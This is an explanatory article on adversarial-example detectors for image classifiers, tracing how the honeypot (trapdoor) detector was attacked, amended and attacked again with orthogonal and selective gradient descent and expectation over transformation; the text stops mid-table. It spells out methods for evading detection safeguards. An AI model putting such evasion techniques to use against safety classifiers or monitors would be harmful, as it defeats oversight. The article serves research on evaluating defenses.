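# Amending a broken attack detector: added randomness, extra layers, and how such changes are tested

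## Detectors, attacks on them, and what an amendment is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual demonstration, an attacker changes the colour values of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture "truck" now labels it "frog". Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build models that resist such inputs, with limited success. Some of them turned to detectors, components that identify altered inputs and reject them, which looked easier to build.

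Detectors have a poor record. One team publishes a detector with good results, another team finds inputs that fool the model and still pass the detector, and the first team changes the design. An amendment is a change that authors make to their published defense after somebody has broken it. The honeypot detector of 2020, which plants decoy weaknesses in a model and watches for inputs that exploit them, was attacked, amended and attacked again. The practical question about any amendment is whether it forces attackers to use more queries, computation, distortion or human hours, or only stops the one attack that was published.

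### The classifier, the detector and the attacker

A classifier f takes an input x and returns a label f(x). For an image, x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. If the true label is y, the attacker wants an altered input x′ that is close to x but for which f(x′) is not y. The distortion bound, written ε, limits how far x′ can be from x. This distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single value, so a bound of 8/255 on an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight levels. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

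Real attackers do not keep to such bounds. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but defend the bound by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

A detector g gives each input a score, and the system rejects the input when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from a second neural network, from statistics of the classifier's internal activity, or from how much the classifier's output changes when noise is added to the input.

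A white-box attacker can read the model and the defense, including all their parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and so either sends a great many queries or builds a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes the attack also works on the original. For example, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that the Boundary Attack, a black-box method, got past Blacklight, a rival detector, in 55% of attempts on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), but needed about 41,000 queries per success.

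### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks descend from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the standard test of a model's resistance. It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the true label. The attacker starts at a random point inside the allowed region and repeats three steps:

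1. Follow the slope. Compute the gradient of L, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that makes the classifier more wrong.
2. Take a step. Move every value a small amount α in that direction.
3. Return to the allowed region. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge.

In symbols, x_{i+1} = Π(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))), where Π is the third step. Suppose a pixel value started at 100 and may change by at most eight levels, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If it is now 107 and the update adds 2, the attacker gets 109 and moves it back to 108.

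Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the slope would do much better. The conjecture holds only where the slope is informative. Some defenses leave the slope missing or misleading while adversarial examples still exist, a condition called gradient masking.

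*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why a detector complicates the attacker's search. Against a classifier alone, the attacker optimizes for a wrong label, which is the harder requirement, and keeps x′ within ε by clipping. With a detector in place, x′ must also score below the threshold, and the set of inputs that do so has no simple shape to clip to.

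Attackers usually add the two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and optimize the sum, with a weight λ on the detector's part. If λ is too low, the detector catches the result. If it is too high, the image passes the detector but the classifier still gets it right, because the attack used the allowed distortion on a condition already met. The λ that works at the start of a search may also be wrong by the end. A failed attack on a detector can therefore mean only that λ was badly chosen. Bryniarski and colleagues instead worked at each step on whichever condition was not yet met. They got past four published detectors, including the honeypot detector, and reduced the accuracy of the protected classifiers to 0%.

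The summed objective is still used. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it with PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. The published formula has no weight to balance the two terms.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest inputs it wrongly rejects, and its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it catches. Given 1,000 honest inputs and 100 adversarial ones, a detector with a 5% false positive rate and a 95% detection rate would wrongly reject 50 honest inputs and miss 5 attacks. About a third of the 145 inputs it rejects would be honest, and that share grows as attacks become rarer.

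Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. The detector in the example is right 95% of the time, but a detector that never rejected anything would be right 91% of the time on the same mix of inputs.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The third number, AUC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC near 0 means that attacks almost always score *lower* than honest inputs, so any threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject nearly all honest inputs. This happens because an attacker who can follow the detector's slope can push the score below that of an average honest image. Reversing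 the detector so that it rejects low scores would not help for long, since the attacker could then aim for the middle of the honest range.

Defenders ultimately care about attack success after detection, which is the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the detector at a stated false positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues report it at a 5% false positive rate. A success rate of 94% could mean that 94% of attempts fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, or that all of them fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%.

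### Why the attacker gets to know the design

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense, with knowledge of how that defense works. Running existing attacks at their default settings is no substitute, because those attacks were tuned on older defenses and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography, where it is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883. Designs leak, and a system that relies on a secret design is hard to secure again once the secret is out. A system that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

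Carlini and colleagues still allow the defender to keep a secret if it can be replaced easily after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Randomness is appealing as an amendment partly because it gives the defender a legitimate secret.

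### The cycle, and three kinds of amendment

Authors publish a detector with its detection rate against some set of attacks. Other researchers design an adaptive attack and report a high success rate. The authors then amend the detector, rerun the published attack, see it fail, and make a new claim.

Rerunning the old attack is a weak test of an amended detector. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. We should therefore expect the old attack to fail whether the amendment is good or bad.

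Amendments come in three kinds, which are often combined. The first adds randomness. The system perturbs the input or examines a random subset of the model's neurons, so the attacker has to find an input that works across most of the possible draws. The second adds checks, such as a further detector or rule, that inputs from both attackers and honest users must pass. The third uses the attack itself. Defenders collect the inputs that evaded the detector, then retrain it or write rules to recognise them, so the attacker has to find adversarial examples that look different.

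### What happened to detectors in 2017 and 2020

First-generation detectors already used all three ideas. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. They tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one fully informed about it, and one who knew its design but not its parameters. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors did not improve robustness, three improved it slightly, and two improved it only on simple datasets.

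The detectors that learned from attack samples did worst. One team retrained its classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the retrained model caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the original, undefended model. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained model directly, they succeeded every time, and the average distortion they needed rose by only 10%.

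Of the ten detectors, the one that used randomness held up best. It used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, and it ran each input many times and rejected those on which the runs disagreed. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner concluded that their objective had varied too much in scale for the search to work, so they replaced it with an average over several copies of the network, each with its random choices frozen. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it needed about five times the distortion, though the changes remained invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. Averaging over random draws has since become the standard way to attack randomized defenses, under the name expectation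 over transformation (EOT).

Adaptive attacks were nearly absent from defense papers in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every new paper included one. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked, some of which were detectors. The original researchers confirmed the results for twelve of them.

Two of these cases bear directly on amendments. The Odds Are Odd proposed a detector that added random noise to each input and checked whether the classifier's scores for the different labels shifted. The paper tested the detector against PGD with EOT, and it held up. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, and that the detector was picking up this confidence as well as the sensitivity to noise. They therefore altered each image to bring its scores close to those of an ordinary image from another class.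 With a single source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these altered images. When they applied EOT to the new goal, it caught none, which was below its false-alarm rate on unaltered images. Averaging over the randomness with EOT was necessary, but it did little when the attack had the wrong goal.

The other case resembles an amendment that adds a check, though different authors made the change. An earlier detector tested only whether predictions stayed stable under noise, and attackers beat it with high-confidence adversarial examples far from the classifier's decision boundary (the border between one label and another). In 2019 Hu and colleagues kept a stability test and added a second test that rejected inputs too far from the boundary, which would have stopped the earlier attack. Tramèr and colleagues then made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the line between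 it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Such points often existed, and the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector flagging any of the adversarial images.

One defense, built from adversarially trained detectors (detectors whose training includes new attacks generated along the way), partly withstood attack. Its stronger version kept 37% accuracy, down from a claimed 55%, at a 5% false positive rate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have survived adaptive attacks, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Papers continue to propose new detectors, and *GraphRectify* (2026) accepts the need for adaptive testing, ending its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and detector together.

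Theory also gives a reason to be wary of large claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size up to ε/2. Suppose the classifier receives an altered image within ε/2 of the original. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original, which the detector accepts, is in range. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct, because the detector is assumed to reject every misclassified input within that distance.

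Nobody could run that search in practice, so the proof does not break any detector. It can still be used to check whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible, assuming that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Tramèr argues for this assumption but does not prove it. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at 8/255 implies 90% for a classifier at 4/255, where the best known result on CIFAR-10 without extra data was then about 79%. Tramèr checked fourteen published detectors this way, and the claims for twelve of them implied a classifier far better than anyone had built.

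## The honeypot detector: first attack, amendment, second attack

The honeypot detector deliberately adds weaknesses to a model, whereas most defenses against adversarial examples try to remove or hide them. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) concluded from the long record of broken defenses that it may be impossible in practice to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples. They proposed to influence which ones attackers find. If a planted weakness is much easier to reach than the model's natural ones, an attack that follows the gradient should end up there, and the defender already knows which activations that weakness produces inside the network.

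### Planting a weakness and recognising it

Shan and colleagues call the planted weaknesses trapdoors. A trapdoor is a faint pattern, written Δ, that makes the model output one particular label whenever the pattern appears in an image. The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a secret trigger makes it misbehave. Here the model's owner plants the backdoor as bait.

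Building and running the detector takes four steps:

1. Make a pattern for each label. The defender scatters five small squares across the image at random, fills them with random noise, and blends them in at 10% strength. A pixel value of 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250 = 115.
2. Train the model on two goals at once. It should give ordinary images their true label y, and it should give images that carry the pattern the trapdoor's label t. Training minimizes L(f(x), y) + w · L(f(x + Δ), t), where w balances the two goals.
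3. Record a signature. The defender feeds the model many images that carry the pattern, reads the activations of the neurons just before the final output, and averages them. If h(x) is the list of activations for input x, the signature is S = E[h(x + Δ)].
4. Compare each new input with the signature. The model first assigns a label. The detector then computes the cosine similarity between the input's activations and that label's signature, and rejects the input if the similarity passes a threshold.

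Cosine similarity, h(x) · S / (‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖), measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To get a 5% false positive rate, the defender sets the threshold at the similarity that only 5% of benign images exceed.

The detector looks for a resemblance in the activations, not in the pixels. In the example above, the trapdoor changed a pixel value by 15 levels, while the PGD attack in the tests could change any value by at most eight, so it could not have copied the pattern at full strength. It produced similar activations through other small changes.

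Shan and colleagues prove that an altered input whose activations closely match the trapdoor's will very probably fool the model. They acknowledge that this does not prove the converse, that every input that fools the model must match the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments for that claim.

Shan and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and the faces of 1,283 people. They gave each model a trapdoor for every label and ran six published attacks against it. The detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 88.3% at a 2% rate. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point.

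Those attackers didn't know about the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues also tested several who did, most of whom tried to remove the trapdoors first. One made a copy of the model, trained the trapdoor out of it, and attacked the copy. The detector caught only 7.4% of the resulting images on traffic signs, but across the datasets tested, at most 6.7% of the images fooled the defended model. Even adversarial examples made on the original model, which had no trapdoors, fooled the defended model at most 3% of the time.

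Removing the trapdoor therefore did not lead to a successful attack. The more direct option was to leave the protected model unchanged and search it for a weakness that did not resemble the trapdoor.

### Carlini's attack

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and co-author of the 2017 attack on ten detectors, contacted the team after the security conference CCS 2020 accepted their paper. He offered to test the defense, and they gave him the code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini kept to a distortion bound of 8/255, which the team had said the defense could withstand. He set out to check their claims of an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks in the original evaluation, which used 6.3 times as much distortion.

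He began with the weighted sum that attackers normally use against detectors. If δ is the change to the image, the attack looks for a δ within the bound that maximizes

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · cos(h(x + δ), S).

The second term penalizes resemblance to the signature. Carlini tuned λ by hand and used 8, after finding that 5 was too small and 10 was too large. After 100 steps of gradient descent per image, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

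This result is odd because Shan and colleagues had already tried the same formula in their own adaptive test, without success. Carlini could not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that only a narrow range of λ values is useful, and a defender who tries a few round numbers could easily miss it.

His second attack dropped the sum. At each step it checks whether the classifier already gives the wrong label:

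- If the label is still right, take a step that makes the classifier more wrong.
- If the label is already wrong, take a step that lowers the similarity to the signature.

Every step now works on a condition that still needs work. The trouble is that the two directions often oppose each other, so that each step undoes the one before. Carlini therefore removed from the classifier step whatever part of it would also affect the detector. Write g_x for the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d for the gradient of the similarity. The corrected step follows

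g_x − g_d · (g_d · g_x) / ‖g_d‖².

This is the standard projection from linear algebra. The dot product of the result with g_d is g_x · g_d − g_x · g_d = 0, so the step is perpendicular to the detector's gradient, and a small enough step leaves the similarity unchanged.

For example, in an image with only two pixels, suppose g_x = (3, 4) and g_d = (2, 0). Following g_x directly would change both pixels, and the change to the first would make the image easier to detect. The dot product g_d · g_x is 6 and ‖g_d‖² is 4, so the corrected step is (3, 4) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). This step changes only the second pixel, which has no effect on the detector at this point.

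The formula in Carlini's paper divides by ‖g_d‖ ‖g_x‖ instead of ‖g_d‖². In the example, this gives (1.8, 4), which still pushes the first pixel in the direction the detector detects. The two versions agree only if the gradients have the same length or are at right angles. Carlini describes the step as orthogonal, so the printed formula is probably a mistake, and anyone rebuilding the attack from the paper should use the standard form.

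With this change the AUC fell to 0.02, meaning that nearly every adversarial image looked less like a trapdoor than the honest images did. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

### Attacking without the signature

Both attacks use S. Shan and colleagues also claimed that their defense withstands an attacker who has the model but not the signature. They assumed that the defender could keep the detector secret and, if it leaked, replace both the detector and the trapdoors.

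The defense assumes that ordinary attacks produce inputs that resemble the trapdoor. If so, an attacker can estimate S by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations of the results. The rest of the attack proceeds as before. The more reliably the trapdoor attracts ordinary attacks, the better the estimate should be. Planting new trapdoors would not help for long, since the attacker could repeat the procedure on the new model.

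Carlini adds a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can find two adversarial examples for the same image whose activations are at right angles, and submits one of them at random. No single signature can be close to both, so a detector that requires a close match can catch at most half of what the attacker sends. This assumes the label has only one signature. A detector with several could have one near each example, and the amendment tried giving each label several trapdoors, among other changes.

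Breaking the defense took two and a half hours, from opening the code to the final result. Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, released a keystroke-by-keystroke record of the session, and says in the accompanying paper that this duration is not unusual for such work. He was not especially proud of the attack. He argues that a defense broken by a novel method can still teach researchers something about adversarial examples, but one broken by well-aimed gradient descent mostly shows that one particular idea does not work.

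### What the amendment changed

The first version of *Gotta Catch 'Em All* dates from April 2019. The final revision is dated 28 September 2020, thirteen days after Carlini posted his recording. It adds a section on his attacks and two possible remedies.

Carlini describes the amendment as "additional randomness and layers." He did not analyze it, which is why his title claims only a partial break. The layers are more likely layers of the network than further detectors stacked behind the first, since Shan and colleagues describe no such detectors. The original design took its signature from the neurons just before the output, while the amended version can draw neurons from several layers of the model.

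The first change is that the detector compares only a small random sample of neurons with the signature, instead of the full list of activations. Earlier in the paper, Shan and colleagues had found that sampling weakens detection only a little. On the traffic-sign model, a sample of about 900 neurons from almost anywhere beyond the first two layers still caught more than 96% of adversarial examples from a standard attack. The defender can also switch samples unpredictably with almost no extra work. Shan and colleagues expected this to hinder the attacker because, they suggest, an attacker who avoids the trapdoor probably does so greedily, so adding or dropping a few neurons could change the outcome.

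The second change is to plant several trapdoors for each label. More trapdoors cover more of the space of possible activations, so an attacker has less room to avoid them all. Shan and colleagues also guessed that the extra training would remove some of the model's natural weaknesses.

They tested both changes on MNIST against two attacks that Carlini had designed. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker knows the trapdoors exactly and searches for an adversarial example as far as possible from the trapdoors' signatures. In the vault attack, the attacker estimates the signatures from ordinary adversarial examples, sorting these into clusters when there are several trapdoors. In both attacks, the attacker could use up to 10,000 optimization steps and knew how many trapdoors each label had.

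The oracle attack's success rate after detection was nearly 90% against the unamended detector and about 40% when the detector used only 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made only a slight difference. The two changes together brought the vault attack's success rate below 40%, though Shan and colleagues note that part of this drop came from errors in the attacker's estimate of the signatures, which more effort would probably reduce.

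A drop from 90% to 40% is large, even though each figure rests on only 50 attacks. But its significance depends on whether the attacker had adapted to the amendment, and the two changes were not tested equally. The attacker knew the number of trapdoors, and the vault attack included a clustering step to deal with several of them. The paper describes no similar adaptation to the random neurons, such as averaging over many possible samples with EOT. This difference may fully explain why the random neurons looked useful and the extra trapdoors did not.

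A second reason for caution is that both attacks optimized the two goals jointly, as Carlini's first attempt did. The alternating, orthogonal steps that had lowered the AUC from 0.46 to 0.02 do not appear in the description of the tests.

Shan and colleagues were candid about what they had done. They call the results preliminary, say that lack of time greatly limited how much they could explore, and conclude that both defenses and attacks need much more work. They also took the effectiveness of Carlini's attacks as evidence that defense papers should include more rigorous adaptive attacks. However, later papers risk citing this quick experiment on handwritten digits as a repaired defense.

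### The second attack

The next attempt came in 2021, when Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues generalized Carlini's alternating attack to work on any detector whose slope the attacker can follow. They also named the problem the attack solves.

They call it perturbation waste when an attack meets one condition by a wide margin but still fails the other. This happens when λ in the weighted sum is badly chosen.

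Selective gradient descent prevents this by never working on a condition once the input meets it. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong label t, the rule is:

- if f(x′) ≠ t, follow the gradient of the classifier's loss;
- if f(x′) = t, follow the gradient of the detector's score.

The attack never adds the two gradients together, so it has no λ to tune, and it no longer matters if one gradient is much larger than the other.

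Orthogonal gradient descent follows the same rule but also removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. Carlini made this correction only to the classifier steps. Bryniarski and colleagues also apply it to the detector steps, so that lowering the detection score does not push the image back towards its true label.

Their formula, like Carlini's, needs careful reading. It subtracts the projection of the detector's gradient onto the classifier's, but to match the surrounding text it should subtract the projection of the classifier's gradient onto the detector's. Read in the usual way, the printed formula gives a step parallel to the classifier's gradient instead of one perpendicular to the detector's. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a later paper on training detectors against such attacks, reprints the formula in the same form.

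Bryniarski and colleagues ran both methods against the honeypot detector on CIFAR-10, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. They used the pre-trained models Shan's team had released, converted to a different software framework. Conversion can introduce errors that make a defense look weaker than it is, so they sent their adversarial images to Shan's team, who confirmed that the images evaded the original detector.

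The share of attempts that both produced the target label and passed the detector was as follows:

| Attack by Bryniarski and colleagues | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |

A bound of 0.031 is the usual 8/255, while 0.01 allows a change of only about two and a half brightness levels. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack therefore succeeded every time with less than a third of the distortion that the defense was claimed to withstand. Bryniarski and colleagues give 2% as the comparison figure for the original evaluation.

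The attack was also cheap to run. Bryniarski and colleagues used a single graphics processor, and their attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes.

The paper's table and text are inconsistent about the orthogonal attack at a 50% false positive rate. The table gives success rates of 93% and 92%, while the text gives a rate above 99.9%. This matters little in practice, because a detector that rejects half of all honest inputs is useless, and the table and text agree that the attack works at 5%. The 50% columns suggest that the orthogonal correction is useful mainly against an extremely strict detector. Selective steps are enough against a moderately strict one, but at 50% they succeed only about half the time, and the corrected steps do much better.

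The attacks also succeeded every time against three other detectors at the 8/255 bound and a 5% false positive rate. One detector looked for signs of tampering in the network's hidden activations, another in disagreements between two versions of the classifier, and the third in the statistics of neighbouring pixels.

Bryniarski and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022, and other researchers soon adopted the orthogonal attack as a test. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), which proposes a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, uses the attack as a benchmark. In the worst case, at 8/255, the detector's score fell to 13.8%. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the score to 94.5%. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against using the attack as a benchmark without thought, because it removes one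 cause of failed attacks and a new defense may require something else.

### Did the second attack break the amended version?

The second attack broke at least part of the amendment. Bryniarski and colleagues say that the detector they attacked used neuron randomization, which the basic version did not. They also list the honeypot detector among the defenses they call "previously unbroken", which would be a strange description of the basic version because one of them had broken it the year before.

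Their account of the randomization is brief, however. The defender ignores a random sample of neurons when computing the signature and ignores the same neurons when testing an input, since the comparison would otherwise make no sense. The account leaves out whether the detector drew a new sample for every input or kept one throughout, and how many neurons remained.

If the subset of neurons never changes, a white-box attacker can read which neurons count and attack those. The detector is then no more random than the original and uses less of the network. Shan and colleagues hoped that switching subsets unpredictably would protect the detector. An attacker would normally counter such switching by averaging over many possible subsets, but Bryniarski and colleagues mention no averaging.

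That omission leaves open whether switching would have saved the detector. If the attack lowers the similarity across the whole list of activations, the result may pass the test for most subsets even though the attacker never targeted any of them. But this is a guess about an experiment the paper does not describe.

It is also unclear how many trapdoors per label the attack faced, though there was probably one, as in the standard configuration. Bryniarski and colleagues write that the defense used "5 sets of randomly selected" 3 × 3 squares for each label. This could mean five trapdoors, but a single trapdoor in the original design consists of five such squares. Checking the code that both teams released should answer this question and the one about switching.

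The headline comparison of 2% with 100% does not measure how much the amendment helped. The 2% is close to the average share of adversarial examples, about 2.5%, that escaped the detector when Shan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with six standard attacks. Those attackers did not know about the trapdoors. The amended detector's own result was an attack success rate of about 40% on MNIST, against an attacker who knew about them. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a different dataset, so their 100% is not directly comparable with that 40%.

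The evidence therefore shows only that leaving out a random sample of neurons did not protect the detector as Bryniarski and colleagues ran it. Their paper leaves open whether a detector that redraws its sample for every input and guards each label with several trapdoors would have done better.

### Later attacks on trapdoor detectors

Some of the literature still repeats the original claims despite both attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the trapdoor model as accurately detecting adversarial examples from state-of-the-art attacks, and its entry on the method mentions no successful attack.

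Meanwhile, *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presented a different way around trapdoors. Carlini's attacks, and those of Bryniarski and colleagues, move an image away from the signature, whereas this one moves it towards honest images of the target label. The attacker averages the activations of those honest images, then alters the input until its own activations are close to that average. If the target is "frog", the altered truck image should produce activations similar to those of a typical frog image.

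The attack treats the detector as a black box. The attacker first generates adversarial examples, submits them and notes which ones the detector flags. The optimization then keeps the new input close to the honest average and also far from the flagged examples. Another constraint keeps the input's activations within the range that honest images of the target label produce, because an input can be near an average and still be unusual.

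Matching a frog's activations threatens the amendment more than moving away from a signature does. A detector that reads only activations has to accept most genuine frog images. If an altered truck image has activations that nobody can distinguish from a frog's, the detector must accept it too, whichever neurons it samples and however many trapdoors the defender has planted. In practice the match will be imperfect, and a sample from layers the attacker did not try to match might reveal the difference. He and colleagues report that the attack works against "different configurations and variants" of trapdoor detection. These may include detectors that sample random subsets of neurons, but the phrase is too general to confirm it.

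DARCY, a 2021 honeypot defense for language classifiers, went through a similar sequence. It protects against universal triggers, which are short strings of words that change a model's prediction when added to almost any input. It plants multiple trapdoors and trains a second model to recognise inputs that fall into them. The DARCY paper tested two adaptive attacks. The first skipped the 20 most effective triggers and used the next one, in case the trapdoors covered only the obvious choices. The second reverse-engineered the trapdoors, built a stand-in for the detector, and searched for triggers that evaded the stand-in.

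According to *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024), both attacks still set off the detector when it had a normal number of trapdoors. Multiple trapdoors seem to have held up better here than on MNIST, at least against attackers who tried to avoid them. The paper changes the attack's goal as He and colleagues did, looking for triggers whose features the detector cannot distinguish from those of ordinary text.

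## What added randomness does to an attacker

The amended honeypot detector samples neurons at random. Other defenses resize each image by a random amount, add noise to its pixels, or switch off random parts of the network. In each case, the output depends on both the input x and a random draw r that the attacker cannot predict, so f(x) becomes f(x; r).

### Noisy slopes and lucky draws

An attack that follows the slope can compute it only for particular draws of the added randomness. Suppose the slope for one pixel value, averaged over all draws, is 1, so the attacker should raise that value. If the slope for a single draw varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 4, about 40% of draws give a negative slope, and the attacker lowers the value instead. Out of 100 steps, about 60 go up and 40 go down, a net gain of 20, so the attack still makes progress but at about a fifth of its normal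 speed.

Randomness also makes it harder to know when an attack has worked. Many attacks stop as soon as the model gives a wrong label, but the model may give the right label again on the next random draw. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed for models without randomness, is ineffective against randomized models. The paper argues that attackers do better to look for inputs with a high average loss across draws than for inputs that the model gets wrong once.

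### Averaging over the draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes that average the attacker's goal. Instead of the loss for one draw, the attacker maximizes

E_{r∼R}[L(f(x′; r), y)],

where R is the distribution of the draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker makes k fresh draws and follows

(1/k) · Σ ∇L(f(x′; r_i), y), summed over i = 1, …, k.

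Each step now takes k times as much computation, while the noise in the slope falls as 1/√k. In the example above, 16 draws reduce the standard deviation from 4 to 1, and the attacker goes the wrong way about 16% of the time instead of 40%. With 64 draws the figure is about 2%. Halving the noise requires four times the computation, so attackers usually choose a moderate k and let the remaining noise average out over many steps. An attacker can average a randomized detector's score in the same way.

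Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make objects that a classifier would get wrong from any angle and in any light. They treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as random draws. They printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. For their three-dimensional models, they averaged over 40 simulated views per step, reusing up to 32 from the step before to reduce computation. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Randomness can therefore require an attacker to use more distortion as well as more computation, and a fixed distortion bound may rule out the extra distortion.

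A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied the method to defenses that used randomness deliberately. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, drops a random set of neurons in every layer, much as the amended honeypot detector leaves out most of its neurons. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. With ten random draws per step and a fix for a numerical fault, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at a distortion bound of 0.031.

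Another defense, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. They had tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". The attack they tested was limited because its inputs worked only for those few combinations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled new combinations at every step, without going through the full list, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

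Some random steps have no usable slope. Guo and colleagues, for example, rebuilt each image from small pieces of clean images, and attributed their good results partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Accuracy again fell to 0% when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense normally but replaces the rebuilding step with a smooth approximation when computing the slope.

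A few draws have often been enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which proposes a randomized defense, used ten draws per step after finding no significant gain from more. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also used ten, against models that label every pixel of an image. Against this attack, random colour changes gave no protection, and random blurring and compression gave very little. Ten draws would lengthen an attack of a few minutes, like those on the honeypot detector, to perhaps half an hour.

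However, EOT has not defeated every randomized defense. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found that random transformations gave no real protection on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but substantial protection on CIFAR-10.

### Why the number of possible draws matters so little

Defenders have also tried to counter EOT by increasing the number of possible transformations. The Barrage of Random Transforms, a reply to the EOT paper, picks several transformations at random from ten groups, randomizes each one, and applies them in sequence. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the number of combinations makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare for all of them.

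An attacker doesn't need to prepare for every possible random choice, though. In an invented example, a detector has 900 neurons and compares a random 45 of them with a stored signature. There are about 10^76 ways to choose those 45, so nobody could try them all. The detector rejects an input when the similarity on the chosen neurons exceeds 0.6. This similarity follows a bell curve centered on the similarity across all 900 neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

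| Similarity on all 900 neurons | Decision using all 900 | Share of random subsets that reject the input |
|---|---|---|
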